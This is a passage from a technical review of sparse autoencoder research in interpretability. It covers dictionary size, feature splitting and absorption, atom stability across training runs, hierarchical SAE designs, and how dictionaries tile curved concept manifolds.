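A small dictionary can be incomplete even if a large enough one would be complete. The second experiment is stronger evidence against canonical units because it concerns large dictionaries. Leask and colleagues trained a second autoencoder on the 49,152 atoms of one dictionary. It had 2,304 atoms of its own, with about four active at a time. It represented an atom for Albert Einstein as a sum of atoms for scientists, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words that start with "E". Given only descriptions of the parts, GPT-4o-mini picked the right original atom out of five in 73% of cases. The parts also resembled the atoms of an ordinary dictionary of similar size. However, the second autoencoder accounted for only 55% of the variance in the original atoms, so the Einstein atom may also contain something that the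 parts lack.

The pressure to use few atoms again explains this. If a network represents three colours and three shapes, a dictionary of six atoms describes a blue square with two of them, "blue" and "square". A dictionary of nine atoms can have one for each combination, so it can describe any coloured shape with a single atom. The larger dictionary gives sparser descriptions, but its atoms are less basic. Leask and colleagues conclude that no single size is right for every purpose and that researchers should try several sizes on the task at hand.

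### The atomic theory

In October 2026, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg replied in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* that basic units may exist after all, and that large dictionaries recover them if enough atoms can be active. They assume that every activation is exactly a sum Σ z_i a_i over M true atoms, with at most K of them active.

The uniqueness theorem compares this true dictionary with any other that also reproduces every activation exactly. Another dictionary with the same number of atoms, M, and the same number of active atoms, K, must contain the same atoms in a different order. No dictionary can reproduce the activations with fewer than K active atoms, and one with fewer than M atoms in total must use at least 2K of them on some inputs.

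The theorem has two assumptions. The first is that no combination of up to 2K atoms comes close to cancelling out, so two different sets of active atoms can't produce the same activation. Formally, if A is the matrix of atoms, there is a fixed γ > 0 such that ‖Av‖ ≥ γ‖v‖ for every coefficient vector v with at most 2K nonzero entries. Any rival dictionary must meet the same condition. The second assumption, richness, is that every set of K atoms occurs together in some inputs, with strengths that vary freely.

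Richness rules out the dictionary of coloured shapes. If "blue" and "square" always had a strength of 1, all blue squares would have the same activation, and one atom could represent them. If the two strengths vary independently, the activations fill part of a plane, but a single atom covers only a line. Richness also requires combinations that never occur, such as "short" without "starts with S", so the theorem describes an ideal case. It also does not cover dictionaries that reproduce activations only approximately, as all trained ones do.

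A second theorem, the recovery principle, covers dictionaries that are too small and only approximate. Let p_i be the probability that atom i is active, and let T(m) be the sum of these probabilities over all atoms except the m most common. Suppose a dictionary of size m has K active atoms and an error within a constant factor of the best possible. It then contains a close match for every atom with

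p_i ≥ C · T(m),

where C does not depend on m or M. As the dictionary grows, T(m) falls, so the guarantee extends from the commonest atoms to rarer ones. Peng and colleagues describe the recovered atoms as a growing "prefix" of the list of atoms sorted by frequency. The theorem assumes that no two atoms always occur together, since no method could then separate them.

The guarantee is weak. If p_i is proportional to 1/i², then T(m) is roughly proportional to 1/m, and the theorem covers about the first √m atoms. Even with a favourable constant of 1, it covers only 64 atoms in a dictionary of 4,096 and 362 in one of 131,072. Dictionaries trained on simulated data recovered a much larger share.

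A third theorem extends the principle to families of one broad atom and two narrow ones, where a narrow atom is never active without the broad one. At first sight it contradicts the results on absorption. For a broad atom p and a narrow atom c, absorption amounts to rewriting the sum as

z_p a_p + z_c a_c = (z_p − z_c) a_p + z_c (a_p + a_c).

In the simulation by Chanin and colleagues, every feature had a strength of 1, so z_p − z_c was zero whenever the narrow feature was present, and the broad atom was inactive. Peng and colleagues let the narrow feature be stronger than the broad one on some inputs. On those inputs, the difference would have to be negative, which a sparse autoencoder cannot produce. Whether absorption is advantageous in a real model therefore depends partly on how these strengths vary. The third theorem also has a weaker conclusion than the second, because it guarantees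 that atoms are active on the right inputs but not that they point in the right directions.

### Tests from 512 to 131,072 atoms

Peng and colleagues tested the theory on two embedding models, Gemini Embedding 2 and Llama-Embed-Nemotron-8B, which turn a text into a single vector for uses such as search. For each model, they trained TopK dictionaries of nine sizes, from 512 to 131,072 atoms, on about 90 million texts. They counted two atoms as a match if their cosine similarity was at least 0.7, and allowed each atom at most one match.

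The theory predicts that many atoms of a small dictionary will reappear in every larger one. In the dictionaries with 4,096 atoms, 73% of the Gemini atoms and 69% of the Nemotron atoms had a match at all five larger sizes. These shares are among the highest. They were 59% and 51% at 512 atoms, and 49% and 39% at 32,768 atoms, even though atoms in the 32,768-atom dictionaries had to match in only two larger ones. The theory also predicts that common atoms will persist more often than rare ones. For dictionaries of 16,384 to 65,536 atoms, a persistent atom was more common than a non-persistent one in 80 to 92% of random pairs.

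Dictionaries trained on different texts should also share atoms. Across five collections of texts, pairs of dictionaries with 16,384 atoms shared 26 to 59% of their atoms. Most pairs of collections shared no principal components, and none shared more than 15%. Principal components are a weak baseline, though, because components with similar variance can rotate into one another when the data change slightly. Some pairs of collections also overlapped, but others, such as the collections with and without Wikipedia text, had no dataset in common.

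The most surprising prediction is that broad atoms lost as a dictionary grows should return when it grows further. Peng and colleagues looked for atoms that correspond to the first letters of a word, the country and continent of a city, and a species' place in biological classification. Average F1 scores at every level of these hierarchies were highest at 65,536 or 131,072 atoms. For some letters, the broad atom disappeared and later returned. The table shows the percentage of words on which the Gemini atom for words starting with "a" was active.

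| Dictionary size | Active atoms (k) | "ab" words | "ap" words | "as" words | "ah" words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 32 | 96 | 88 | 99 | 100 |
| 2,048 | 32 | 24 | 34 | 39 | 100 |
| 131,072 | 128 | 95 | 93 | 98 | 100 |

At the middle size, separate atoms for "ab", "ap" and "as" replaced the broad atom for most of these words. At the largest size, the dictionary contained both the narrow atoms and the broad one.

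### Why tight sparsity could cause splitting

Peng and colleagues explain the middle stage with an example about pets. If a dictionary has only one atom for the whole family, the best one is a mixture that is active on all pets. If it has two, the best ones are "pet plus dog" and "pet plus cat", and neither is active on every pet. With three, it can represent "pet", "dog" and "cat" separately, but every text about a dog then needs two active atoms. If the limit on active atoms is too strict, it favors the mixtures even when the dictionary has room for all three.

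The table doesn't separate the effects of dictionary size and k, because k rose from 32 to 128 along with size. Peng and colleagues therefore retrained some of the smaller dictionaries with k = 128. The dip at middle sizes disappeared, and they concluded that splitting may come mainly from allowing too few active atoms. This agrees with the finding that absorption is more common in sparser dictionaries. It also makes the return of the "a" atom poor evidence for the effect of size, since the atom might never have disappeared if k had been high enough.

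A higher k that prevents splitting in a small dictionary can also make its atoms less stable. When k was raised, the share of atoms that reappeared at every larger size fell from 73% to 59% in the Gemini dictionary with 4,096 atoms, and from 59% to 43% in the one with 512. For Nemotron, the share fell less, and it rose slightly at 32,768 atoms.

The appeal to sparsity also makes the theory harder to refute. The theory predicts that clusters of similar atoms will break up in a large enough dictionary, but Anthropic's dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet, which have up to 34 million atoms, still contain such clusters, including one for places in San Francisco. Peng and colleagues infer that the sparsity penalty was too strong. They may be right, but the same explanation could be given for any large dictionary that shows splitting. To rule it out, researchers would need to determine the right number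 of active atoms independently. One proposal is to adjust that number until the atoms are as close to perpendicular as possible.

### Different seeds, different atoms

If atoms are real units, two training runs that differ only in their random starting weights should find the same ones. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of TopK dictionaries on the same activations in the same order. They counted an atom as shared if its encoder and decoder vectors both had a cosine of at least 0.7 with those of the same atom in the other dictionary. The dictionaries shared 42% of 32,768 atoms on an MLP layer of Pythia 160M and 30% of 131,072 atoms on Llama 3 8B. Across nine Pythia runs, about 35% of the atoms in a dictionary appeared in none of the other eight, and some of these had clear meanings. Agreement rose with longer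 training but fell with larger dictionaries and with higher k, the number of atoms allowed to be active at once, so an overly strict limit on active atoms is unlikely to be the main cause of the disagreement.

Peng and colleagues ran a similar check on Gemini and found that 92% of atoms in a dictionary of size 512 had a match in a second run, compared with 87% at 4,096 and 54% at 32,768. They compared only decoder vectors, which is a looser test. At 32,768 atoms, using a new seed changed almost as many atoms as moving to the larger dictionaries did, so much of the apparent effect of size may be ordinary variation between runs. Such variation among rare atoms is consistent with the recovery principle, which guarantees nothing about them. But most atoms in a large dictionary are rare, so the theory doesn't establish how much of the dictionary is reliable in practice.

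In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) studied how reliably atoms reappeared across 96 runs on one layer of GPT-2, each with a dictionary of 16,384 atoms. On average, an atom reappeared in about 75% of the other runs, but most atoms reappeared either almost always or almost never. The unstable atoms were active less often and tended to respond to word fragments, capital letters or punctuation. Removing stable atoms from the reconstruction damaged the model's next-token predictions much more than removing four times as many unstable ones, a number chosen to make up for their lower frequency.

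Together, the unstable atoms occupy much the same subspace in every run, so they are not simply noise. Their individual directions within that subspace seem to differ from run to run. However, the subspace has an effective dimension of about 60% of the whole activation space, so some overlap would be expected anyway. Curved concepts may be one cause of the instability, because many different sets of atoms can cover them equally well.

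### What matching atoms cannot establish

The strongest evidence for the atomic theory comes from embedding models, and Peng and colleagues suggest testing it next on the residual streams of language models. The wording of the input also affects what a dictionary can find. For cities, they had to embed questions such as "what continent is Paris in", because without the question no dictionary of any size had an atom that reliably detected the continent.

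Finding matching atoms in two dictionaries also does not show that the network uses them. The dictionaries could agree because the same patterns are common in the texts, even if no later computation depends on them. Conversely, *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) warns that a dictionary's functional behaviour does not guarantee reproducible atoms.

Finding out what a network uses requires intervening on it. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, held single atoms of Claude 3 Sonnet at artificial values while the model ran. One atom was active on many kinds of programming error. When they set it to three times its usual maximum, the model produced an error message for correct code. When they set it to a large negative value, the model predicted the output that faulty code would have given without the error. This is good evidence that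 the model can use that direction in a way that matches its description, though the researchers picked atoms with clear meanings and pushed them far outside their normal range. The atoms that recur across dictionary sizes in the two embedding models still need a comparable test, such as whether changing one alters which texts the model places close together.

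## Dictionaries that keep broad and narrow concepts together

Feature splitting and absorption both make a dictionary lose its broad atoms, so several groups have designed sparse autoencoders that keep both broad and narrow atoms. These designs draw on a proposal about how networks arrange nested concepts such as animal, mammal and dog.

### The geometry of nested concepts

Park, Choe and colleagues (2024), in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, give each concept a vector with a definite length as well as a direction, in coordinates based on the causal inner product. They predict that the vector for "animal" is perpendicular to the difference between "dog" and "animal". The reason is that turning a dog into a cat should not change how likely the model is to mention an animal at all. Here is a small example:

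- animal = (2, 0, 0)
- dog = (2, 1, 0)
- cat = (2, −0.5, 0.87)
- horse = (2, −0.5, −0.87)

The difference between dog and animal is (0, 1, 0), which is perpendicular to animal. Dog, cat and horse all have a dot product of 4 with animal, so one readout detects all three. Dog and animal themselves are far from perpendicular, with a cosine of 0.89. The three siblings form a triangle, a simple case of a simplex, whose k corners span k − 1 dimensions. In slides on the same paper, Choe, Veitch and colleagues (2025) extend the rule to longer chains, where the step from dog to poodle should be perpendicular to the step from animal to dog.

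Park and colleagues tested this on 957 concepts from WordNet, a database that organizes English words into categories and subcategories. They used the vectors that the language model Gemma assigns to its output tokens. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) points out that this approach leaves out the earlier layers and any concept longer than one token, such as "Babe Ruth".

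The simplex is weak evidence, because any four points form a tetrahedron unless they lie in one plane, and random points in thousands of dimensions almost never do. Classifiers also tend to move their categories to the corners of a simplex in the final layer, a result called neural collapse. *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry* (2026) cites work that extends this result to next-token prediction.

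*The Geometry of Feelings and Nonsense in Large Language Models* reports that the right angles also appear where they should not. A short calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose every word has a random vector of length one, A is the average over N animal words, and D is the average over the n dog words among them. Random vectors are nearly perpendicular, so only the n shared words contribute to D · A, which is about n/(nN) = 1/N. The squared length of A is also about 1/N, so (D − A) · A is close to zero even though the vectors contain no hierarchy.

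Kiho Park replied to the critics by splitting the data so that one concept's words no longer contained the other's, which removes this effect. After the split, the shuffled vectors were no longer orthogonal, but the model's real vectors still were. In the random example, with 10 dog words and 90 separate animal words, the cosine between D − A and A would be about −0.32. Park's test is convincing evidence that the right angles in the real vectors are not just a product of overlapping word lists.

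The hierarchical geometry of concepts may come from the statistics of text. Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, assume that two words appear together more often the closer they are in the WordNet tree. They fitted the co-occurrence score at tree distance d as 1.967 · e^(−1.235d). One example tree has organism at the top, plant and animal below it, and flower, tree, bird and fish at the bottom. In the matrix of these scores, the strongest pattern that separates plants from animals has an eigenvalue of 2.7, and the pattern that separates bird from fish has an eigenvalue of 1.8, so PCA lists the broad split before the narrow one.

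Nava and Wyart found this order in word2vec vectors and in Gemma's output vectors, in both cases well above a baseline with shuffled labels. Vectors built from the fitted formula alone also had differences nearly perpendicular to the parent, so the geometry, though real, is not evidence that the model has a special mechanism for hierarchies.

### Nested prefixes

Suppose a text about dogs has the activation (2, 1, 0). Absorption replaces the dog atom (0, 1, 0) with a combined atom along (2, 1, 0), so the animal atom (1, 0, 0) no longer activates on text about dogs.

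Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, make absorption expensive. A Matryoshka SAE, named after the Russian nesting dolls, rebuilds each activation several times, using only the first m atoms of the dictionary for each of several sizes m. Apart from a term that revives inactive atoms, it minimises

Σ_m ‖x − x̂_m‖²,

where x̂_m is the reconstruction from the first m atoms. If the smallest prefix contains the animal atom but no dog atom, the animal atom can lower the first error on (2, 1, 0) from 5 to 1. Staying silent would leave the error at 5, whatever the later atoms do. The protection only works across the boundary between two prefixes, however. Two atoms in the same block are both present or both absent in every reconstruction, so the nested loss does nothing to stop one from absorbing the other.

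Bussmann and colleagues trained dictionaries of 65,536 atoms on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, with prefixes of 2,048, 6,144, 14,336, 30,720 and 65,536 atoms. For comparison they used BatchTopK, a version of TopK that fixes the average number of active atoms over a batch of inputs. With 40 atoms active on average, the results were:

| | Matryoshka | BatchTopK |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption rate on first letters | 0.05 | 0.49 |
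| Atoms needed per first letter | 1 | 3 |
| Variance explained | 70% | 72% |

Training took about 50% longer. The lower reconstruction quality had little effect on the model's predictions, at least when more atoms were active. Bussmann and colleagues also ran 35 probing tasks, in which a classifier identified a property such as a text's language or sentiment from the single most useful atom. Matryoshka atoms did better than BatchTopK atoms at every sparsity level. As the dictionaries grew from 4,000 to 65,000 atoms, the Matryoshka design improved or held steady on almost all measures, while other designs often got worse.

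These comparisons are all between sparse autoencoders. In *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, Martin-Linares and Ling (2026) note that when labels are available, simple classifiers trained directly on the activations often match or outperform them.

Martin-Linares and Ling also point out that nested training doesn't guarantee the same atoms in every run or at every sparsity level. To get a reusable set, they trained a Matryoshka dictionary, scored the atoms in its smallest reconstruction by their effect on next-token prediction, and kept the fewest atoms that accounted for 90% of the total. They then copied the encoder vectors of these atoms into a new dictionary, froze them and retrained everything else. After seven such cycles, they had a core of 197 atoms that were selected in both of the last two. This core improved several benchmark scores. But because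 they copied the encoder vectors from one cycle to the next, the overlap isn't evidence that separate runs agree.

### Choosing atoms from what is left

Costa, Fel and colleagues (2025), in *From Flat to Hierarchical*, change how the autoencoder picks its atoms instead of changing the loss. An ordinary encoder computes all the strengths at once. Their matching-pursuit SAE, or MP-SAE, starts with the whole activation as a remainder r and finds the atom d with the largest dot product d · r. It then subtracts (d · r)d from the remainder and repeats the search. Since atoms have length one,

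d · (r − (d · r)d) = d · r − d · r = 0,

so the new remainder is perpendicular to the atom just chosen. On (2, 1, 0), the method takes the animal atom with strength 2, is left with (0, 1, 0), and then takes the dog atom. This matches the predicted geometry, in which each narrower concept adds a perpendicular step.

Costa and colleagues tested MP-SAE on simulated activations made from 20 concepts. Eleven were parents, and three of these had three children each. Ordinary dictionaries absorbed the parents. Matryoshka dictionaries avoided this only in some runs. MP-SAE recovered every concept when the correlation between siblings was 0 or 0.3, but only part of the structure when it was 0.6. At 0.9, it kept the levels separate but lost the similarity between siblings.

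The rule for choosing atoms does not prevent absorption alone. If the dictionary contains a combined atom along (2, 1, 0), its dot product with the activation is 2.24, which exceeds the animal atom's 2, and the search ends after one step. Such atoms were less useful in the simulation because the strengths of parent and child varied independently, so a combined atom could not reconstruct every input. MP-SAE could also add atoms until almost no error remained, whereas the other designs had to average 1.36 active atoms per input.

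On four image models, MP-SAE explained more of the variance than other designs with the same number of active atoms. It can also use more atoms after training without raising the error, whereas TopK's error can rise. Costa and colleagues present MP-SAE as a tool for studying one kind of structure and say they did not aim to build a better autoencoder.

### Explicit parents and children

Neither design records which atom is the parent of which. Researchers usually infer this afterwards from coverage, calling B a child of A if B is active only when A is active. *Tree SAE* gives an example where this fails. One atom was active on time words such as "today" and "morning", but also weakly on "Republican" and "Democrat", so an atom for political words counted as its child under the coverage rule.

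The paper also trains a linear classifier to detect the inputs on which the child is active, and requires both the parent's and the child's decoder vectors to align with the classifier's direction. The political atom fails this second condition because the time atom contributes almost nothing to that direction.

A Tree SAE builds the links into the dictionary. Each atom above the bottom layer of the tree is assigned to a parent or to an imaginary root, and its activation becomes

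f*_child = f_child if the parent is active, and 0 otherwise.

The loss sums reconstruction errors layer by layer, much as in a Matryoshka SAE, so parent atoms must be useful without their children. The gate rules out absorption between linked atoms, because if the animal atom were inactive on dogs, its dog atom would be inactive too. An atom elsewhere in the tree could still absorb the animal feature.

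*Tree SAE* compares all these designs on layer 5 of GPT-2 small, with about 24,000 atoms each. Tree and Matryoshka dictionaries had similar, low rates of absorption and splitting, and the Tree dictionaries reconstructed activations better. MP-SAE reconstructed activations best, but it did worse than plain TopK on absorption and splitting, and its atoms were the hardest to interpret. This fits the arithmetic of the combined atom and shows that good reconstruction doesn't guarantee low absorption and splitting or interpretable atoms.

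Tree dictionaries also had by far the most parent–child pairs that met both conditions. The training objective was built to produce such pairs, so the result shows that the training works, not that GPT-2 has more hierarchy than other methods detect.

Because the tree is rigid, a child whose parent is rarely active gets little training and can become permanently inactive. To limit this, the training procedure periodically moves inactive children to parents with a large accumulated error. In one four-layer dictionary, the share of inactive atoms in the third layer was 8% without this step and close to zero with it. The paper still lists inactive atoms as a limitation, along with some remaining links that fail the second condition.

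### When one shared atom is cheaper

In *HiPACE*, Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) derive the sparsity penalty at which a dictionary does better to drop the narrow child concepts and keep only their broad parent. They call this absorption, a term also used for nearly the reverse case, where a narrow atom keeps a broad one from activating.

Let v be the parent's direction and let each child be v + αr_i, where the r_i are perpendicular to v and to one another and all have length one. If k children are present at once, the activation is kv + αΣr_i. The penalty is λ for each active atom. There are two simple ways to describe the activation:

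- One atom per child rebuilds it exactly and costs λk.
- The parent atom alone misses αΣr_i and costs α²k + λ.

The parent alone is cheaper when

λ > α²k/(k − 1).

With α = 0.5, the threshold is 0.50 for two children and 0.31 for five. With one child there is no threshold, because using the child's atom gives a loss of λ, while using the parent's gives λ + α². This case matters most for a taxonomy, since a single word rarely names both a dog and a cat. The formula predicts that the dictionary will always keep the child atoms and lose the parent, which is the familiar problem of splitting.

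Zhang and colleagues also argue that Matryoshka training lowers the threshold to α². If the smallest prefix supplies an atom along v, the only remaining choice is whether to add each r_i, which adds a penalty of λ and removes an error of α². Nested training would then discard narrow detail at a lower penalty. This is consistent with the drop in absorption from 0.49 to 0.05, because absorption concerns gaps in broad atoms.

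The argument holds only if the first atom points along v, which the model of the data does not ensure. The single atom that best reconstructs these activations points towards the average child, which is about 10 degrees from v when there are eight children and α = 0.5.

Comparing the two costs on simulated data reproduced the formula in all 30 settings, which is little more than a check of the algebra. Trained TopK dictionaries came close to the predicted crossover in 12 of 16 settings. The main test on a real model failed. Zhang and colleagues had preregistered a prediction that, across 50 WordNet families in Pythia 160M, the predicted threshold would have a correlation of −0.6 or lower with a measure of how often a family's members share one top atom, but the correlation was +0.41.

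They traced much of this to family size and developed a new measure, which compares how well parent and child atoms match the directions in the activations. They then fixed its definition and tested it on new families. The correlations were −0.61 at layer 6 and −0.91 at layer 11, and random groups of siblings did not reproduce them. This second test was fair, but they developed the measure only because the first test failed, it takes a different form at each layer, and the results come from one small model.

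### A hierarchy in the loss or in the network

In the simulation by Costa and colleagues, the nested loss used to train Matryoshka dictionaries gave siblings negative correlations even when the true siblings were perpendicular. This probably happens because a parent atom that has to reconstruct inputs without its children drifts towards their average, and the child atoms then have to subtract the excess. The simplex also predicts that siblings point away from each other. In the animal example, the steps to dog, cat and horse have a cosine of −0.5 with one another. A researcher who sees this pattern in a Matryoshka dictionary therefore cannot tell from the dictionary alone whether it comes from the nested loss or from the model's activations.

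Estimating the same concept vectors from labelled words, without a dictionary, would help show whether the pattern comes from the network or from the dictionary's loss. If the labelled vectors lack the pattern, the loss produced it. Agreement between dictionaries with different objectives would also be some evidence that the pattern comes from the network, though agreement between Matryoshka and Tree dictionaries would be weaker evidence because their losses are so similar. Neither check would show that the network uses the levels separately.

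That requires changing one level and observing the others. Zhang and colleagues added parent and child directions to Pythia's residual stream and measured the model's preference for the parent word. Both directions raised that preference by the same small amount, 0.052, so the experiment did not separate the two levels. This result is unsurprising under the predicted geometry, because the vector for "dog" contains the vector for "animal". A sharper experiment would add only the difference between the "cat" and "dog" vectors. The model should then switch from one animal to the other, with its preference for "animal" unchanged. Predictions that depend on which animal it is, such as barking or purring, should also change.

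## What sparse dictionaries do to curved structures

Nested concepts can still be built from straight directions, one for each step from broad to narrow. But the weekday loop needs at least two directions at once, and nothing in ordinary sparse autoencoder training keeps those two together. Bhalla and colleagues worked out what can happen to such a loop when a dictionary reconstructs it from a few atoms at a time, then looked for the predicted outcomes in simulated data and Llama 3.1 8B.

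### Activations as sums of curved pieces

They start from their general form of the linear representation hypothesis, in which an activation is a sum of points on a few manifolds. They call this an additive mixture of manifolds, and in coordinates it is

x = Σ_{i∈S} m_i, with m_i = γ_i(θ_i) V_i + b_i

S is the set of concepts present in the input. θ_i is the position of concept i on its manifold, and γ_i converts this position into k_i coordinates. These coordinates lie along perpendicular directions, which are the rows of V_i, and b_i is a fixed shift. For the ideal weekday circle, θ is the angle 2πd/7, γ(θ) is r(cos θ, sin θ), and the rows of V are e₁ and e₂.

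The original hypothesis is the special case in which every concept has one coordinate, no shift, and γ_i(θ) = θ with θ ≥ 0.

### Three ways to cover a circle

A dictionary can reconstruct the points of a circle in several ways:

- In capture, a small fixed group of atoms spans the plane of the circle. The same group reconstructs every point, and its strengths serve as coordinates.
- In shattering, many atoms each cover a short arc. With 24 atoms, each might cover 15 degrees and then hand over to its neighbour.
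- In dilution, there are also many atoms, but several are active at every point and their arcs overlap heavily.

Shattering and dilution are both forms of tiling, which means covering a manifold with local atoms. All three outcomes can give a low reconstruction error, so the error alone is not enough to tell which one has occurred.

The formal definition of capture allows only as many atoms as the manifold has embedding dimensions, which is two for a circle. An ordinary sparse autoencoder cannot meet this standard for a circle centred on the origin, because it never gives an atom a negative strength. Two atoms therefore reach only the wedge between them, and covering the whole circle takes at least three.

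### When a small group is enough

Bhalla and colleagues prove that capture follows under certain conditions. Let k be the manifold's embedding dimension (not the number of active atoms), and let μ be the largest absolute dot product between two different atoms. Suppose that some k atoms span the manifold's subspace and that

μ < 1/(2k − 1).

If the dictionary reconstructs the manifold to within an error of λ, an idealised search for sparse sums can reconstruct it from those k atoms alone, to within a constant times λ.

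The circle shows where the bound comes from. Let a point on it be x = c₁d₁ + c₂d₂, where d₁ and d₂ are the two atoms that span the plane and |c₁| ≥ |c₂|. The dot product of x with d₁ has absolute value at least (1 − μ)|c₁|, while its dot product with any atom outside the pair has absolute value at most μ(|c₁| + |c₂|) ≤ 2μ|c₁|. A search that always takes the atom with the largest absolute dot product therefore chooses from the pair if 1 − μ > 2μ, or μ < 1/3. It then subtracts the best fit and repeats on the remainder, which still lies in the plane. For k atoms, the same comparison gives 1 − (k − 1)μ > kμ, which is the condition in the theorem.

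The theorem implies little about what training will produce, because it assumes that the right k atoms already exist and replaces the trained encoder with a step-by-step search. Its condition on μ also rules out tiling. For a circle, every pair of atoms must be more than 70 degrees apart, counting opposite directions as the same, and a plane has room for only two such atoms.

### Forty-eight known shapes

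For the simulation, Bhalla and colleagues made six versions of each of eight shapes: circles, spheres, tori, Möbius strips, rolled sheets, helices, discs and line segments. They gave every shape the same typical size and a random orientation in 128 dimensions. Each simulated activation was the sum of one random point from each of four shapes, plus a little noise. They trained TopK dictionaries of 512 atoms on two million of these sums, allowing between 3 and 25 active atoms.

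Capture was measured as how much of a shape's true contribution remained when only the few atoms that best spanned it were left on. It was best with about four active atoms. With fewer, unrelated shapes shared atoms, and with many more, redundant atoms were active at every point.

This optimum is puzzling because four active atoms allow only one per shape. One atom cannot locate a point on a circle, and four of these shapes together have about ten embedding dimensions. The method for grouping atoms described below worked best with 8 to 16 active atoms, which fits that count better. The benchmark is also easier than it sounds, because the embedding dimensions of all 48 shapes add up to about 126, just under the 128 available. The shapes therefore interfere with one another but are not quite in superposition.

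### Local atoms in Llama

Bhalla and colleagues trained 25 dictionaries of five designs on activations from layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B, using 500 million tokens. Each dictionary had 32,768 or 65,536 atoms. For the main analysis, they kept only the dictionaries that explained more than 85% of the variance. The test concepts included colours, temperatures, ages, weekdays, years and places.

None of the designs achieved compact capture. As the researchers added atoms one by one, explained variance kept rising well past each concept's embedding dimension before levelling off. They conclude that current sparse autoencoders dilute manifolds, and say that diluted groups are often ten times larger than the embedding dimension.

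Individual atoms responded to only part of a concept. Some atoms for years were active for one final digit, and others responded to the decade. Weekday atoms were selective for particular days. Goodfire's *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?*, a short account of the same work, describes two atoms for temperature, one labelled "Cold weather and its effects" and the other about extreme heat. Both labels are accurate, but neither refers to a temperature scale.

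The levelling-off point is weaker evidence here than in the simulation, where each shape's true contribution was known. The weekday prompts also varied the time of day, so some of the extra atoms may represent the time of day. The published curve averages over concepts and designs, which hides any single concept that a dictionary did capture.

### Grouping atoms by when they are active

If a manifold is spread over many atoms, one way to recover it is to find out which atoms belong together. Bhalla and colleagues do this with the Ising model, which physicists developed to describe magnets made of many small parts that each point up or down. The procedure has five steps:

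1. Run many inputs through the dictionary and record each atom i as s_i = +1 if it is active and −1 if it is not.
2. Model the probability of a whole pattern of active atoms as p(s) ∝ exp(Σ_{i<j} J_ij s_i s_j + Σ_i h_i s_i). The number h_i accounts for how often atom i is active in general, and the coupling J_ij for the direct link between atoms i and j.
3. Fit these numbers by predicting each atom from all the others. In this model, the log-odds that atom i is active are 2(h_i + Σ_j J_ij s_j). A penalty removes weak couplings, which matters because 32,768 atoms form 537 million pairs.
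4. Divide the atoms into communities with strong couplings inside them, whether positive or negative.
5. Keep a community if a few principal components account for most of the variation in its strengths, as they should for a low-dimensional shape.

The couplings should also show how the dictionary covers the manifold. Captured atoms are active together and have positive couplings, shattered atoms exclude one another and have negative ones, and diluted groups have a mixture. The rule for capture is less clear when strengths cannot be negative. For example, four atoms at right angles around a circle span its plane, but opposite atoms are never active together.

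Engels and colleagues found their weekday circle by grouping atoms with similar directions. This method can work when neighbouring tiles form a chain, but it fails for captured atoms, which may be perpendicular, and for tiles with gaps between them. On a circle, atoms a quarter-turn apart have a cosine similarity of 0 and opposite atoms have a cosine similarity of −1, even though they all belong to the same concept.

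Bhalla and colleagues compared five measures of similarity on nine atoms, three each for colours, weekdays and temperature. Ising couplings separated the three concepts clearly, unlike similarity of direction. But a much simpler measure, the probability that one atom is active given that another is, separated them about as well. The case for the Ising model therefore rests mainly on the theoretical result that two atoms with a coupling of zero are independent given the states of all the others. This result requires every pattern of active atoms to be possible. A TopK dictionary with exactly k active atoms does not meet this requirement, because the states of all the other atoms determine the last one.

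The search without labels used a BatchTopK dictionary, in which the number of active atoms can vary. It recovered groups for temperature, colours and political bias. It also found a group the researchers had not looked for, which tracks how uncertain or imprecise a scientific measurement is.

### Unstable atoms and weak steering

Bhalla and colleagues suggest that tiling explains why separate training runs find different atoms. If eight atoms cover a circle evenly, turning them all by the same angle gives an equally good cover. However, the two sets would still count as matching under the usual comparison of atom directions. Even after a turn of 22.5 degrees, which misaligns the sets most, every atom has a cosine of 0.92 with an atom in the other run, above the usual threshold of 0.7. The explanation works better for concepts that spread over more dimensions. In three dimensions, an atom's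 best match among three perpendicular pairs of opposite atoms can have a cosine as low as 0.58, which is below the threshold.

Training may also mix atoms more than a simple rotation does. Gerasimov and colleagues simulated 80 features that each had their own direction and 20 that shared a plane. The 80 reappeared in nearly every run, while the 20 reappeared about a quarter of the time.

In GPT-2, however, the share of unstable atoms depended heavily on the training method, even with the same activations. Gerasimov and colleagues found that 9.8% of atoms were unstable in a TopK dictionary with 64 active atoms, but only 0.3% were unstable in a dictionary with about 62 active atoms trained with a sparsity penalty. The second dictionary explained less of the variance, 83% compared with 89%. Paulo and Belrose also found that dictionaries trained with a sparsity penalty were more stable. Unstable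 atoms typically activate on word fragments and punctuation, which are not obvious candidates for smooth curves either.

Comparing whole groups gives some support to the geometric explanation. When Bhalla and colleagues compared different dictionaries on the points of one known manifold, the patterns of activity aligned strongly even though the atoms did not. But some alignment is unavoidable, because any dictionary that reconstructs the points well must preserve their arrangement.

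Tiling could also explain why changing a single atom often steers a model poorly. On a weekday circle of radius 1, adding the Thursday atom with strength 1 to a Monday activation gives a point only 0.45 from the centre, halfway between the directions of Tuesday and Wednesday. With strength 5, the direction is nearly right, but the point is four times too far from the centre. To land on Thursday, we also have to reduce Monday.

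Studies often find that sparse autoencoders steer models weakly. Stanford's *Methodological disaster zone* cites the AxBench benchmark, on which sparse autoencoders did worse than simple baselines, and *From Weights to Activations* (2026) rates their steering results as mixed. Curvature may be one reason, but poor feature selection may be another. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, in a 2025 paper cited by *Look Before You Steer* (2026), argue that sparse autoencoders steer well if one selects the right features. A direct test of the role of curvature would compare how well models can be steered with atoms that tile a known curve and with atoms for concepts that lie along a single direction.

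### How many atoms a curve can take up

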